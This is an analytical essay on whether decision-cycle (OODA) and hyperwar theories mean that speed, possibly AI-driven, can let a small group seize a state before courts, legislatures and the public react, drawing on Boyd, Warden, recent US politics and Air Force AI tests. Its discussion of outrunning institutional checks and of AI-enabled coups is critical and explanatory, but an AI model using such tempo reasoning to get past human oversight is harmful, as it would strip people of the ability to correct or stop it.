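# Decision-cycle and hyperwar arguments applied to political seizures of power

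## The claim that speed alone can defeat a political system

The decision cycle, or OODA loop, is a model of conflict that John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel, developed in the 1970s. In this model, each side repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides what to do, and acts. Some military theorists use it to argue that a side that acts faster than its opponent can decide will confuse the opponent, then paralyse it, and so bring about its collapse. Political commentators began to apply this argument to election campaigns in 2015 and have since applied it to governments. Writers on hyperwar, meaning war in which automation removes people from most decisions, expect artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the cycle almost to nothing. If they are right, and if the argument holds outside war, a small group with fast enough machines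 might take over a state before anyone could stop it.

### The basic terms

Tempo is the pace of a side's actions relative to the opponent's ability to respond. Suppose two bakeries share a street. One owner changes her prices every morning. The other has to consult two partners, which takes three days. On Thursday he matches the bread price she set on Monday, but by then she has put it back up and is selling cakes at half price. Each of his answers would have been right on the day he began working it out, but is out of date by the time he acts.

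If a baker changes her prices again before her rival has finished responding to her last change, Boyd's followers would say she is acting inside his decision cycle. They expect that if she keeps doing this, he will be paralyzed. He would still have his ovens, flour and staff, but he would not know what to charge. In a political or military contest, a paralyzed opponent still has powers or forces but can no longer use them coherently.

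A coup is a sudden, unlawful seizure of state power, usually by soldiers or other people inside the state. In a self-coup, the leader is already in office and unlawfully suspends or overrides the other branches of government. "Political seizure" covers coups, self-coups and seizures by outsiders. Reaction lag is the time between a move and an effective answer to it by a court, a legislature, an official body or the public. If a judge rules against a government within a week but higher courts suspend the ruling for a year, the lag is a year, because the ruling has no effect until then.

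### How the idea moved from war to politics

Josh Marshall, the editor of the news site Talking Points Memo, applied the decision loop to Donald Trump in August 2015 after a reader suggested it. In *Always Attack! Some Thoughts On Politics in a Time of Trumpism* (2023), published on the site, he recalled that the loop helped to explain why Trump did so well in political fights that he entered on impulse and without any theory.

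A much longer treatment followed in December of that year, during the contest for the Republican presidential nomination. The Federalist's *Military Strategist Explains Why Donald Trump Leads—And How He Will Fail* contrasted Trump's habits with those of a conventional campaign, in which consultants, policy advisers and pollsters review each important message before the candidate delivers it. They do this because one bad statement can lose an election, but it takes time, and Trump wrote his own material. By the time the staff of Jeb Bush, an early favourite, had agreed on a reply to one insult, Trump was attacking from another direction. Ambiguity also helped him, because for months his rivals could not tell whether he was running in earnest, seeking publicity or preparing to stand as an independent.

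Speed was only part of this explanation. The Federalist also pointed to a field of 17 candidates, an angry electorate and Trump's huge advantage in free television coverage. Trump had spent $217,000 on campaign advertising, against Bush's $28.9 million. The Federalist forecast that he would fail once the contest widened, much as Japan did after its rapid conquests of 1941 and 1942, but he won the nomination and the presidency. The same theory was used to explain his lead and to wrongly predict his defeat, which suggests that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

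In Britain the target changed from rival candidates to institutions. Pike (2019) reported in *The US fighter pilot inspiring Boris Johnson's most powerful adviser* that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, named Boyd as an inspiration. A few months later, with Parliament deadlocked over leaving the European Union, Ball accused Cummings in *The menacing military strategy behind Dominic Cummings' Brexit game plan* of waging a "political blitzkrieg" on the country's institutions through contradictory threats and impossible deadlines. Ball thought many members of Parliament were thoroughly disoriented. But he also recorded that Johnson declared he would not ask the EU for more time, then sent the letter asking for it within hours. Johnson was still legally required to send it, even though his opponents were confused.

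### Praise, warning and analysis

Trump's return to office in January 2025 revived the idea, now applied to the whole federal government. Supporters used it to praise the administration. In *Speeding through the Loop*, a February commentary for the online magazine The Pamphleteer, Hunt (2025) argued that the administration's critics could see each new action but could no longer orient themselves. His evidence is thin. After a plane crash in Toronto, former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg publicly asked how many Federal Aviation Administration employees the government had just dismissed. His successor replied the same evening that it had dismissed fewer than 400 of 45,000, none of them air traffic controllers. Hunt treats Buttigieg as a disoriented critic, but Buttigieg held no office, so he had no powers that confusion could have kept him from using.

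People close to the administration made similar claims. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, had already described the method in a 2019 interview, Frontline's *Steve Bannon*. He regarded the press as the real opposition and believed it could focus on only one thing at a time. If the White House announced three things a day, he said, reporters would chase one and the other two would go through. Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff for policy in the second term, believed that Trump's enemies had limited bandwidth, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *Trump’s ‘Flood the Zone’ strategy leaves opponents gasping in outrage* (2025). Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), said that his team worked 120 hours a week and its "bureaucratic opponents" worked 40, which was "why they are losing so fast" (Fortune, 2025). In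 another post, which Entrepreneur reported, he compared civil servants who take weekends off to a team that leaves the field for two days.

Critics described much the same conduct as a danger. The Bulwark's *In High-Speed Power Grab, Trump Seeks to Remake the Federal Government* warned in the administration's second week that the pace was meant to overwhelm lawmakers, watchdog groups, journalists and the public. By September 2026, a Supreme Court justice had made a similar complaint. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘lightning speed’ outpaces the courts* (2026) quoted a dissent in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the president's approach "Catch-Me-If-You-Can". A White House spokesman replied in the same article that there was no time to waste. Both sides largely agreed that the speed worked, though they disagreed about whether it was good.

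The Washington Post described the strategy without taking either side, and *Trump Keeps His Opponents Off Balance* (Goddard, 2025) reproduced the central passage in March 2025. According to the Post, the strategy was to overwhelm opponents with action, "outrun the usual checks on executive power" and change the country so quickly that some effects might be irreversible even if courts later stepped in. The passage combines two mechanisms. Opponents may become too disoriented to know what to fight, which is the confusion Boyd had in mind. The second mechanism does not depend on confusion, because a judge may understand what has happened and rule correctly, but too late to reverse it.

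Semafor's *Trump blitzes Washington with intentional flurry* (2025) quotes an aide who said the plan was "blitzing as much as we can until everyone is just tired". Some senators doubted that there was a strategy. The Republican Susan Collins attributed the pace to Musk's management style, and her colleague Eric Schmitt attributed it to energy pent up during four years out of power. Marshall, too, had seen no theory behind Trump's conduct in 2015. A high tempo can disorient opponents whether or not anyone planned it. But someone who means to seize a state has to hit particular targets in a particular order, and an unplanned burst of activity is poor evidence that such a plan would work.

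### The claim at its strongest

None of these writers sets out the whole argument that speed can defeat a political system. The version below combines the parts they do set out and extends them to a deliberate seizure of power.

1. Every part of a political system has a reaction lag. Judges need a plaintiff, evidence and argument. Legislators need a majority. Members of the public need to learn what has happened and to guess whether others will act.
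2. A group seizing power can move faster than that lag and on many fronts at once. Each answer then deals with a situation that has already passed, and nobody has the attention to follow the whole.
3. Some of the moves are irreversible. Once enough of them are complete, courts and legislatures keep their legal powers but have no useful way to exercise them, and people who might have resisted give up. The system is in a state of paralysis, and the seizure succeeds.
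4. AI removes the limits on the attackers' own pace. Software that plans and executes at machine speed could finish the sequence before the first human institution has responded.

A government lawyer came close to conceding the third step in June 2026, when a federal appeals court heard a challenge to the White House ballroom that Trump had demolished the East Wing to build. One judge asked whether the courts would be unable to do anything if the government moved very quickly to bulldoze the Statue of Liberty. The Justice Department's lawyer answered, "I think that's right, yes," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

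Musk's arithmetic shows why the fourth step matters. A week has 168 hours, so even a team that never slept could work only about four times as many hours as a bureaucracy on a 40-hour week. Machines don't have that limit. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) extends Boyd's theory to military operations that use AI, and the research organisation Forethought has studied AI-enabled coups directly.

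### Why a political system may be a different kind of target

A political system has no single commander to confuse, unlike a fighter plane or an army. A federal judge can block an order without knowing what dozens of other judges are doing that day or asking Congress for permission. Three weeks into Trump's second term, Wittes (2025) made a related point in *Are the Courts Up to the Situation?* He accepted that nobody, including the judges, could see the whole picture, and he expected mistakes. But he was fairly confident that the courts could manage the caseload, because they are used to sorting large masses of litigation and can correct errors on appeal.

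In the 2015 campaign, Ben Carson, a retired surgeon, rose in the polls alongside Trump and seemed unaffected by him. The Federalist attributed this to Carson's habit of ignoring news from outside a few favoured sources, because speed cannot disorient an opponent who has not noticed it. A court that considers only the case in front of it has some of the same protection against confusion, but this does not prevent irreversible change.

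Many parts of a political system can also resist late. Courts and electorates can return to the same dispute months or years afterwards, whereas a pilot who reacts too slowly may be dead, and Scott Walker, another early favourite in 2015, ran out of money and left the race within weeks of Trump's surge. MS NOW's *Why Trump's White House executive order blitz stalled out*, a commentary from mid-2026, argued that the administration had opened so many fights at once that the resulting lawsuits slowed it down. Its best evidence is a memo by Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, who in October 2025 considered a proposal to invoke the Insurrection Act, a law that lets the president use troops at home. Scharf warned that the resulting litigation might cancel out any flexibility the president gained.

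### Two claims that commentators run together

Almost everything the commentators describe bears on the claim that speed helps a seizure of power, meaning that a group that moves faster has a better chance, other things being equal. But Musk and Bannon talk as though it proved that speed alone is enough, so that a fast group would win even if soldiers, officials, judges and the public were not inclined to go along with it.

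Wittes listed four reasons why the courts might fail to restrain a president: they may have to act on incomplete information, be unable to repair the damage, not want to intervene, or be unable to enforce their orders. Speed makes the first two worse but has little to do with the others. If judges sympathise with the president, or if he can safely ignore them, the courts won't stop a slow seizure of power either.

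Speed helped a great deal in the ballroom case, but it depended on higher courts letting the work continue. A crew of 250 worked 20 hours a day, seven days a week, during the lawsuit. A trial judge had ordered the work to stop, but higher courts kept putting that order on hold. At the end of August 2026, five Supreme Court justices let construction proceed on the ground that the challengers probably had no right to sue, and expressly declined to say whether the project was lawful. If the trial judge's order had taken effect at once, the crew's pace would not have helped unless the government was prepared to defy a court.

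Speed is also hard to separate from what makes it possible. Trump's aides told Semafor that they had planned the opening weeks for years. The Bulwark described how officials circulated instructions for placing federal employees on paid leave, then two days later announced the closure of the government's diversity programmes and the removal of their staff. Moving that quickly depended on earlier planning and on having loyal people in the right offices. A plotter without either could not simply decide to go faster, although AI might supply some of the missing planning and labour.

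Seizing a state also differs from building a ballroom, which stays built, because the new rulers need soldiers, tax collectors and clerks to keep obeying them every day. Supporting the stronger claim would require a case in which a fast-moving group took power and kept it even though those people were inclined to disobey.

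## The military theory: Boyd's decision cycle and Warden's parallel attack

Commanders have valued speed since ancient times, and John Boyd did not claim the idea was new. His version came from air combat. In the Korean War, American F-86 Sabre pilots shot down about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every aircraft they lost, although the MiG was technically superior in many ways. Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, attributes part of that record to the Sabre's hydraulic controls, which let a pilot switch between manoeuvres more quickly. Just as a MiG pilot began to respond to a turn, the Sabre would change direction, and his response would no longer fit the situation. Boyd flew the Sabre in Korea and based his later work on that observation.

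After he retired in 1975, Boyd studied military history from the Second World War back to the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, and generalized the lesson of the dogfight into a theory of conflict. He never published the theory, but presented it in slides that he kept revising. Air University Press printed the 1987 version long after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). The argument about speed comes from its longest part, the briefing "Patterns of Conflict".

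### From a quick turn to a collapse

Boyd's reasoning begins with how people picture their situation. A commander who sees tanks moving north pictures an attack in the north and prepares for one. Forming this picture takes time, and the picture is useful only if the situation lasts long enough for him to act on it. If the enemy keeps changing what it is doing before he can act, its behaviour looks ambiguous because no picture fits for long. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, summarises the method as repeatedly changing the situation before an opponent has worked it out.

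The opponent is now acting on an outdated picture of the situation. Boyd called the gap between what people expect and what they face a "mismatch", and he predicted that they would overreact to some events and underreact to others. A commander who expects tanks in the north may rush his reserves there to meet a few decoys, and dismiss the first reports of an attack from the south. Attackers can also create a mismatch by means other than speed. Boyd advised them to slow the opponent down by distorting what he can observe, and he listed deception and novelty alongside fast manoeuvres.

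As confusion spreads, officers who have received several contradictory reports begin to doubt the people who sent them. Boyd thought that trust held an army together, so he regarded mistrust as a weapon in its own right. He aimed to create "many non-cooperative centers of gravity". The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term "centre of gravity" for a hub from which an enemy draws its power and movement, and he wanted to find the main one and destroy it. Boyd, as Fadok explains, believed that an enemy has many hubs, which get their strength mostly from working together, and he preferred to attack the connections between them.

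Finally the opponent turns inward. Boyd's phrase for this was to "fold adversary back inside himself". The staff spend their time reconciling reports and arguing about whom to believe, and they lose touch with the enemy. Boyd had a theoretical reason to expect this to make things worse. In a 1976 essay he combined Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system tends to increase. He concluded that nobody can understand a system from the inside alone, and that trying to do so will produce more disorder. The argument is suggestive as an analogy, but it does not prove anything about a headquarters, because the three results are about mathematical proofs, particles and heat.

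Boyd expected an army paralysed in this way to lose its will to resist. But he wrote that collapsing the enemy's will is "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" unless the attacker can break the bonds that hold the enemy together. Speed is one way to break those bonds, but it does not do so automatically.

The United States Marine Corps took up these ideas more fully than any other service. In the foreword to *A New Conception of War* (Brown, 2018), the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper recalls that a junior captain, John Schmitt, drew on Clausewitz, Sun Tzu and Boyd when he wrote the Corps's main manual, *Warfighting*, in the late 1980s. Boyd's admirers also made a bolder claim about tempo. *A Critique of The Boyd Theory* (Polk, 1999) quotes a summary of the theory in which the slower side falls farther behind with each action until it ceases to be effective. If that is right, even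 a small advantage in pace will eventually win, provided the faster side can keep going.

### Twelve moves inside one decision

Suppose an attacker makes a move every 2 hours and a defender needs 24 hours to observe, orient, decide and issue an order. The attacker makes 12 moves in that time, so an order the defender issues at midnight on Monday is based on the situation at midnight on Sunday.

If he starts afresh every midnight from the situation as it then stands, his order will be 12 moves out of date on Tuesday and still 12 on Friday. This gap is large, but it will grow only if something else happens, and there are two obvious possibilities.

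The defender may fall behind because unanswered moves accumulate. If the attacker makes 12 moves a day and the defender, taking them one at a time, deals with one, 11 are waiting after the first day and 77 after a week. Alternatively, confusion may slow the defender down. Fadok describes disorientation steadily lengthening the decision loop until it becomes "a death trap". If the first decision takes 24 hours and each one after it takes 50% longer than the last, the second takes 36 hours and the third 54. The attacker makes 12 moves during the first decision, 18 during the second and 27 during the third.

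Both possibilities depend on how the defender organises his work. Suppose he has 12 officials, each of whom also needs 24 hours to respond but can act without asking the others. If each handles one of the day's 12 moves, every response still comes a day late, but no backlog builds up. The outcome also depends on what the moves do. A single order may be enough to clear 12 empty buildings that the attacker has occupied, but it can't restore 12 bridges he has blown up, however well the defender understands the situation.

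### Warden and the attack on everything at once

John Warden, a United States Air Force colonel, also developed a theory of paralysis, though Fadok reports that he had only a superficial knowledge of Boyd's ideas. Warden was looking for a way to choose targets for air power, and in late 1988 he proposed that planners treat any enemy, from an industrial state to a guerrilla band, as a system of five concentric rings.

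Warden described the enemy as a system of five concentric rings. From the centre outward, they are leadership, organic essentials (the supplies the system needs to run), infrastructure, population, and the armed forces in the field. He compared this system to a human body, in which the brain corresponds to leadership, food and oxygen to organic essentials, bones, muscles and blood vessels to infrastructure, cells to the population, and white blood cells to the armed forces. Armies have traditionally begun by fighting the outer ring, but Warden argued that aircraft could fly over it and strike the centre.

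Warden was especially interested in decapitation, which means killing, capturing or cutting off an opponent's leaders in the hope that the rest will stop functioning. Where attackers could not reach the leaders, he advised hitting whatever in the other rings would put the most psychological pressure on the leaders. To find targets, a planner divides each ring into five smaller rings, and divides those again if necessary, until a vulnerable point appears.

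Warden also wanted attackers to strike in parallel, hitting many of these vital points at nearly the same time. One advantage is that the defender can't make repairs between strikes. For example, if a country has ten power stations and enough engineers to repair one a week, an enemy who bombs one station a week will never have more than one out of action. With the same number of bombs, the enemy could hit all ten in a night and leave the country without power, and the engineers would need ten weeks to finish restoring it.

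Warden expected parallel attack to eliminate the enemy's response altogether. He said action and reaction had been "a function of serial war and the imprecision of weapons". He called fast parallel campaigns "hyperwar" some two decades before other writers applied the word to automated warfare in 2017. His planning had guided the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, and the coalition's victory strengthened his confidence.

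He even put the relation between force and morale into a formula:

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

Warden's formula multiplies an enemy's physical strength by its morale, so the product is zero if either term is zero. He said he could in principle know everything about an enemy's physical strength and almost nothing about its morale, so he proposed reducing physical strength to zero and ignoring morale. Fadok points out that this means annihilating the enemy, which Warden himself considered rare and usually unwise. Anything less leaves morale in the equation, so an attack that halves the enemy's physical strength but doubles its morale leaves the product unchanged.

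### Confused opponents and disabled ones

According to Fadok, Boyd aimed at psychological paralysis and Warden at physical paralysis. Boyd's methods might leave an opponent with working radios but unable to make sense of the messages, while Warden's might leave him without radios even if he understood the situation perfectly.

The distinction is useful for politics because a defence against one kind of paralysis may not work against the other. A judge who concentrates on the case in front of her is hard to confuse, but her concentration doesn't make it harder to lock her out of the courthouse. Plotters who detain legislators, cut telephone lines and occupy television stations are trying to cause physical paralysis, which doesn't depend on confusing their victims.

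Both theories have the same weakness when the target is a government. Fadok observes that Boyd, and often Warden too, wrote about a state's decisions as if one rational person made them. He contrasts this with the political scientist Graham Allison's 1971 argument that analysts can also explain government actions as the product of organisational routines or of bargaining among officials. Warden replied that planners could also break the leadership ring down in those ways. That is reasonable, but it loses some of the simplicity that made the central ring attractive. If a country's leadership consists of a cabinet, two chambers, fifty governors and several hundred judges, there may be no single central target to attack.

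Fadok also warns that a population or an army may fight on after its leaders have decided to stop, and that some opponents may have so many parts able to do the same job that they have no vulnerable centre. He still thought paralysis was possible. He expected organisations to become networks that depend less on orders from the top, and he suggested that future attackers would target the channels through which the parts share information. In a political system, that would mean isolating courts, legislators, journalists and the public from each other, much as Boyd wanted to cut the connections between an enemy's hubs.

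### Is there a loop at all?

Jim Storr, a British officer, argued that "there is no OODA loop" and called the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed". He reasoned that a division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so going through the cycle in strict order would take at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War and other recent operations reacted far faster. Storr's explanation was that soldiers observe, orient and act continuously, and make decisions from time to time, rather than waiting until they have finished acting to look around again.

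Storr is right about the sequence, and this matters for the worked example above. A staff that plans tomorrow's operation during today's can produce a new plan every 12 hours, even if each one takes 36 hours from the first discussion to the last shot. It can also drop a plan halfway through if the situation changes. An attacker who estimates the defender's cycle by adding up the stages will therefore overestimate it. But a division that needs six hours to react is still late against an enemy who moves every two, even if its staff doesn't work in a loop.

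Other soldiers doubted that a lesson from air combat would apply on the ground. Polk, a United States Army major who largely sided with Boyd, collected several of their objections. Robert Bateman, an army captain, pointed out that a pilot sees his enemy and moves his own aircraft, whereas a senior commander usually works from imperfect reports and can act only by giving orders, which start new cycles among his subordinates. A decision that takes a minute at the top may take a day to reach the people who carry it out, and may arrive garbled. Polk cites a study of Marine units by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that subordinates in the field understood their commander's intent only half the time.

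Huba Wass de Czege, who was assigned to write the army's main operations manual, thought that Boyd's followers overestimated how easily armies fall apart. He cited the German invasion of the Soviet Union as one of many cases in which soldiers faced overwhelming odds without becoming passive. He also noted that a bluff works only if the opponent is clever enough to notice it but not to see through it. Daniel Bolger, another critic, suspected that the famous German and Israeli victories owed more to the poor quality of the losers than to the winners' methods. His suspicion is hard to dismiss, because a weak army tends to be slow as well as easy to beat, and a historian who looks only at the result may credit the winner's speed.

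Fadok made a different objection, which is that Boyd assumed his tempo would matter to the enemy, when the enemy may decline to speed up. He compares war to a basketball game in which one team relies on fast breaks. The other team can hold the ball, slow the game and win, even though its players are still slower. In war, no clock prevents a side from doing this indefinitely. Mao Zedong planned China's resistance to Japan on this principle. He accepted that Japan would win for some time, and he intended to survive until its advantages had worn away.

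### The defence that speed was never the point

Boyd's defenders accept much of this criticism but reply that his critics have attacked a caricature. In the foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), Boyd's biographer Grant Hammond complains that many people misread the loop as a way to win by speeding up. Boyd wanted variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative together. In his introduction to the 2018 edition of the slides, Hammond adds that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

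On this reading, orientation is the most important part of the cycle. Boyd said that it "shapes the way we interact with the environment", including what we notice. A sound understanding of the situation often lets someone act quickly without stopping to deliberate. If that understanding is false, acting quickly only brings mistakes sooner. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay in Boyd's defence, warns that a focus on absolute speed can mislead, and gives the example of a contestant who uses his understanding of how his rival thinks to set up a deception. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* attributes the paralysis of Japan's decision-making during the 1945 Soviet attack on its forces in Manchuria partly to the pace of the advance and partly to a fatal gap between what the Japanese believed and what was happening.

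This version of the theory is better than the caricature, and Boyd's slides support it, but it gives much less support to the claim that speed alone wins. Boyd's defenders would dismiss Elon Musk's claim that his team was beating the bureaucracy because it worked three times the hours, since that argument is only about speed. Their version is also hard to test, because they can credit a faster side's victory to its speed and blame its defeat on poor orientation. Unless someone can judge the quality of each side's orientation before the result is known, no outcome could count against the theory.

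### What Boyd advised about bystanders

Boyd advised using a fast tempo against enemies. Richards puts Boyd's advice for dealing with allies and the uncommitted in a separate category, grand strategy, which Boyd ranked above the conduct of operations. Boyd said a side should strengthen its own resolve, drain its enemy's, "attract the uncommitted", and end the conflict on terms that do not lead to another. He thought this required a vision appealing enough to win over uncommitted people.

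Boyd applied the same thinking to civil conflict. He advised governments facing guerrillas to root out corruption, choose competent and popular leaders and remedy the grievances that bring the guerrillas support. In a footnote he added that anyone who could not carry out such a programme "might consider changing sides".

Boyd saw that his advice on building support seemed to conflict with his advice on spreading fear and confusion. He resolved this by arguing that a quick victory avoids heavy casualties and widespread destruction. A regime that falls apart quickly also looks "corrupt, incompetent, and unfit to govern", and a victor who then offers generous terms can make a lasting peace. The argument is also relevant to coups, because people are unlikely to defend ministers who spend the first day issuing contradictory statements.

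But his solution works best when the enemy and the bystanders are different people, and in a political seizure they overlap. A new ruler needs the obedience of soldiers, officials and judges, most of whom have not taken sides when the seizure begins. Moves too fast for the opposition to follow are also too fast for them. For example, a treasury official might hear on Monday that her minister has gone, on Tuesday that her department is to merge with another, and on Wednesday that Monday's announcement no longer applies. The new ruler has not had time to win her over, and she may have learned only that she cannot rely on what he tells her.

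Boyd saw uncertainty and mistrust as things to inflict on an enemy, but a ruler cannot inflict them on opponents alone. If his speed alienates bystanders, then by Boyd's standards he is making a mistake at the highest level, even if he wins every exchange below it. The remedy would be to choose moves that the uncommitted can accept and to slow down when they need time to accept them. Some rulers may believe, perhaps correctly, that they can do without goodwill because people will obey out of fear or because they expect the ruler to win, but Boyd's grand strategy does not support this view.

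### Five conditions for collapse

Speed alone leads to collapse only if all five conditions below hold. The list is an inference from Boyd's and Warden's theories, the worked example and the objections. Neither theorist drew up such a list, and Boyd might well have disputed parts of this one.

1. The opponent has one decision centre on which the rest depend. The backlog in the worked example grew because every move went to the same desk, and decapitation works only if the outer rings stop when the central one does. Where several centres can act without waiting for each other, an attacker who confuses or captures one still has to deal with the rest.

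2. The opponent must answer each move. Mao did not try to match Japan's pace, and a basketball team can hold the ball. An opponent who can safely ignore most moves, or deal with a dozen of them in one answer, does not fall behind at the rate at which the attacker acts.

3. Late answers are worthless. This may be because the damage is permanent, or because nobody will carry out the answer by the time it comes. If a correct answer next month would restore most of what the opponent has lost, the attacker has gained a month.

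4. The attacker does not need the cooperation of the people being outrun. A conqueror who only wants to destroy an army can afford to leave its staff bewildered. Someone who wants to take over a tax office cannot, because bewildered staff will not collect much tax even if they are willing to obey.

5. The attacker can keep up the pace without ruinous error. Attackers have to observe and orient too, and their subordinates also misunderstand orders. Small mistakes may not matter if the next move corrects them. A mistake that turns the army against the attacker, or reveals the plan too early, can end the attempt before a slow opponent has done anything.

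A dogfight meets all of these conditions. One pilot makes every decision for his aircraft. He has to respond to an enemy on his tail, and he dies if he responds too late. His attacker wants nothing from him, and the fight ends before exhaustion can set in. A fighter pilot would understandably come to believe in tempo. An army fits the conditions less well, since its units can sometimes fight on without orders and it can give up ground to gain time.

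Attackers can try to create the conditions that are missing. An ultimatum forces an opponent to answer a move he would rather ignore, and demolition makes a late answer worthless. If the opponent's centres do not all depend on a single one, an attacker can try to strike them all at once, as in Warden's parallel attack. This becomes harder as the number of centres rises. If each strike independently has a 95% chance of disabling its target, the chance of disabling all of 20 centres is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Whether the failures matter depends on what a single surviving centre can do.

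## Hyperwar: what automation adds, and what tests of AI-assisted command have measured

An attacker who wants to hit twenty centres at once has to work out how to disable each one, issue the orders and change the plan when some of the strikes fail. The coalition against Iraq flew more than 1,300 combat sorties in the first 24 hours of its 1991 air campaign, but its staff had been planning since the previous August. John Warden called this kind of campaign "hyperwar", meaning that the strikes were almost simultaneous, though people still chose the targets and flew the aircraft.

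Hyperwar got its present meaning in July 2017, in a U.S. Naval Institute article by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition. They wrote that it was "not a new term", though later writers often credit them with coining it. They said that in the Second World War it implied a global war with many theatres, but they gave no example of that use, and their short history of the word leaves out Warden. They redefined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. They expected machines to compress the decisions as well as the action, which Warden had wanted to compress.

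### Why machines might decide faster

Allen and Husain argue that a commander can consider only so many questions in an hour, and that tired people make worse decisions. Software does not tire, and an extra copy costs little, so an army could make as many decisions at once as its computers allow. It could also copy a program that has learned to attack air defences straight into another aircraft, whereas a new pilot needs years of training. People would set broad aims, and machines would make, carry out and adapt the plans.

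Such an army could coordinate many actions at once, which matters because a small force only has to be stronger than its enemy in one place until reinforcements arrive. *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) describes a method of dividing the battlefield into cells and having software repeatedly compare the two sides' strength in each cell as forces move.

Suppose a defender spreads 1,000 vehicles evenly over 100 cells, ten to a cell. An attacker with 100 drones is outnumbered ten to one overall, but if all the drones gather in one cell, they outnumber the vehicles there ten to one. They can win there and move on to the next cell. Husain concludes that a small, mobile force under AI control could "always outmaneuver and outmass" a much larger one at critical points.

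If the vehicles in the eight neighbouring cells arrive in time, the drones face 90 vehicles instead of ten and lose almost all of their advantage. Fast software helps the attacker pick the right cell, but the plan also needs drones that travel faster than the defender's vehicles.

Husain's other evidence is mostly single tasks at which software has beaten people. AI won a dogfighting contest against a human F-16 pilot in 2020, and his company's software was faster and more accurate than people at deciding when to abandon a take-off. Husain sells AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the dogfight result can be confirmed without relying on him. However, Boyd's theory fits dogfights best, so the win is weak evidence that the theory will work elsewhere.

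### An opponent with no loop at all

Boyd wanted to get inside the opponent's decision cycle, or OODA loop. Kallberg (2018), in *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond*, argued that a fast enough cyberattacker would not need to do this, because acting beyond the opponent's comprehension "removes the OODA loop".

Jan Kallberg, who worked at the US Military Academy, reasoned that as a cyber conflict speeds up, each side approaches a point, which he called the Comprehension Barrier, where it can no longer understand what is happening. In his account, human deliberation fails first, followed a little later by responses that leaders have authorised in advance and defences that rely on machine learning. If one side passes the barrier and stays in control, it can still see the network and choose targets. Its opponent has nothing accurate to observe, so it cannot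 orient itself, make a sound decision or affect events. Kallberg called this battlefield the Zero Domain, because it has zero opponents.

His paper is a short research note that introduces a concept. It describes no experiment or past conflict in which this happened, and it gives no way to measure where the barrier lies. The reasoning also depends on features of computer networks, where attackers are often anonymous and targets lack what Kallberg calls "object permanence", since a machine that was on the network a minute ago may have vanished or changed. A parliament building does not move, and if soldiers surround it, members outside can see them even if every computer in the capital has failed.

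Kallberg also conceded that the slower side's loop will "reemerge" if the faster side cannot keep up its pace. An opponent who survives until then can observe and respond again, so the attacker has to achieve something lasting before slowing down. For a plotter, that probably means getting people to obey him while his opponents are still confused.

### The case in 2025 and 2026

Michael Raska, a defence scholar in Singapore, made a more cautious case in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He expected highly autonomous decision cycles to develop over the next two decades. AI would process sensor data continuously, adapt to the enemy's tactics and, in emergencies such as a hypersonic missile attack, act on preset rules without waiting for a person. His present-day example was Ukraine, where AI can search drone footage in seconds,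 a task that might take a human operator hours.

That example supports the claim that AI shortens observation. The rest was a forecast, and Raska warned that an enemy could use decoys or false data to mislead the system. If the system acts before anyone has checked the data, its speed helps the enemy.

Lacey (2026) went much further in *Humanity's Last Order*. He predicted that in wars after 2030, AI would control all military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any country that insisted on keeping people "in the loop" would lose. He thought that people "on the loop", who supervise a machine and can step in, would also be too slow. He still expected officers to need a deep understanding of war and commanders to set the purpose of an operation.

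Lacey's predictions depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He expected it by 2035 even on cautious assumptions, but acknowledged that many analysts think bottlenecks will slow progress. His description of today's systems as "narrow" understates what they can do. One of his own examples is Maven, the American targeting system used in the 2026 war with Iran. He reports that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude, a general-purpose language model, made it ten times faster again, a fifty-fold gain if both figures describe the same process.

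Even if Lacey is right about the early engagements, a government that loses them can still have ministers, courts and a population that refuse to cooperate with the winner.

### What the Air Force measured

The United States Air Force tested some of these claims about speed in 2025, in three Las Vegas experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle management is the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Software teams built AI tools for one part of this work, and military personnel used them in simulated combat.

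In the April experiment, American and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI, then through a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the tools made decision-making seven times faster. The staff dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, and the AI made errors at about the same rate as humans. Because the run with AI always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not a seven-fold gain. The Air Force could have ruled out this effect by having half the staff start with the AI.

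The July experiment was about matching weapons to targets. A Space Force general said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster and produced about three times as many options. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been measuring different things, such as the computer's running time and the time a team needed to finish the task. The gain was large either way, but these accounts don't establish its exact size.

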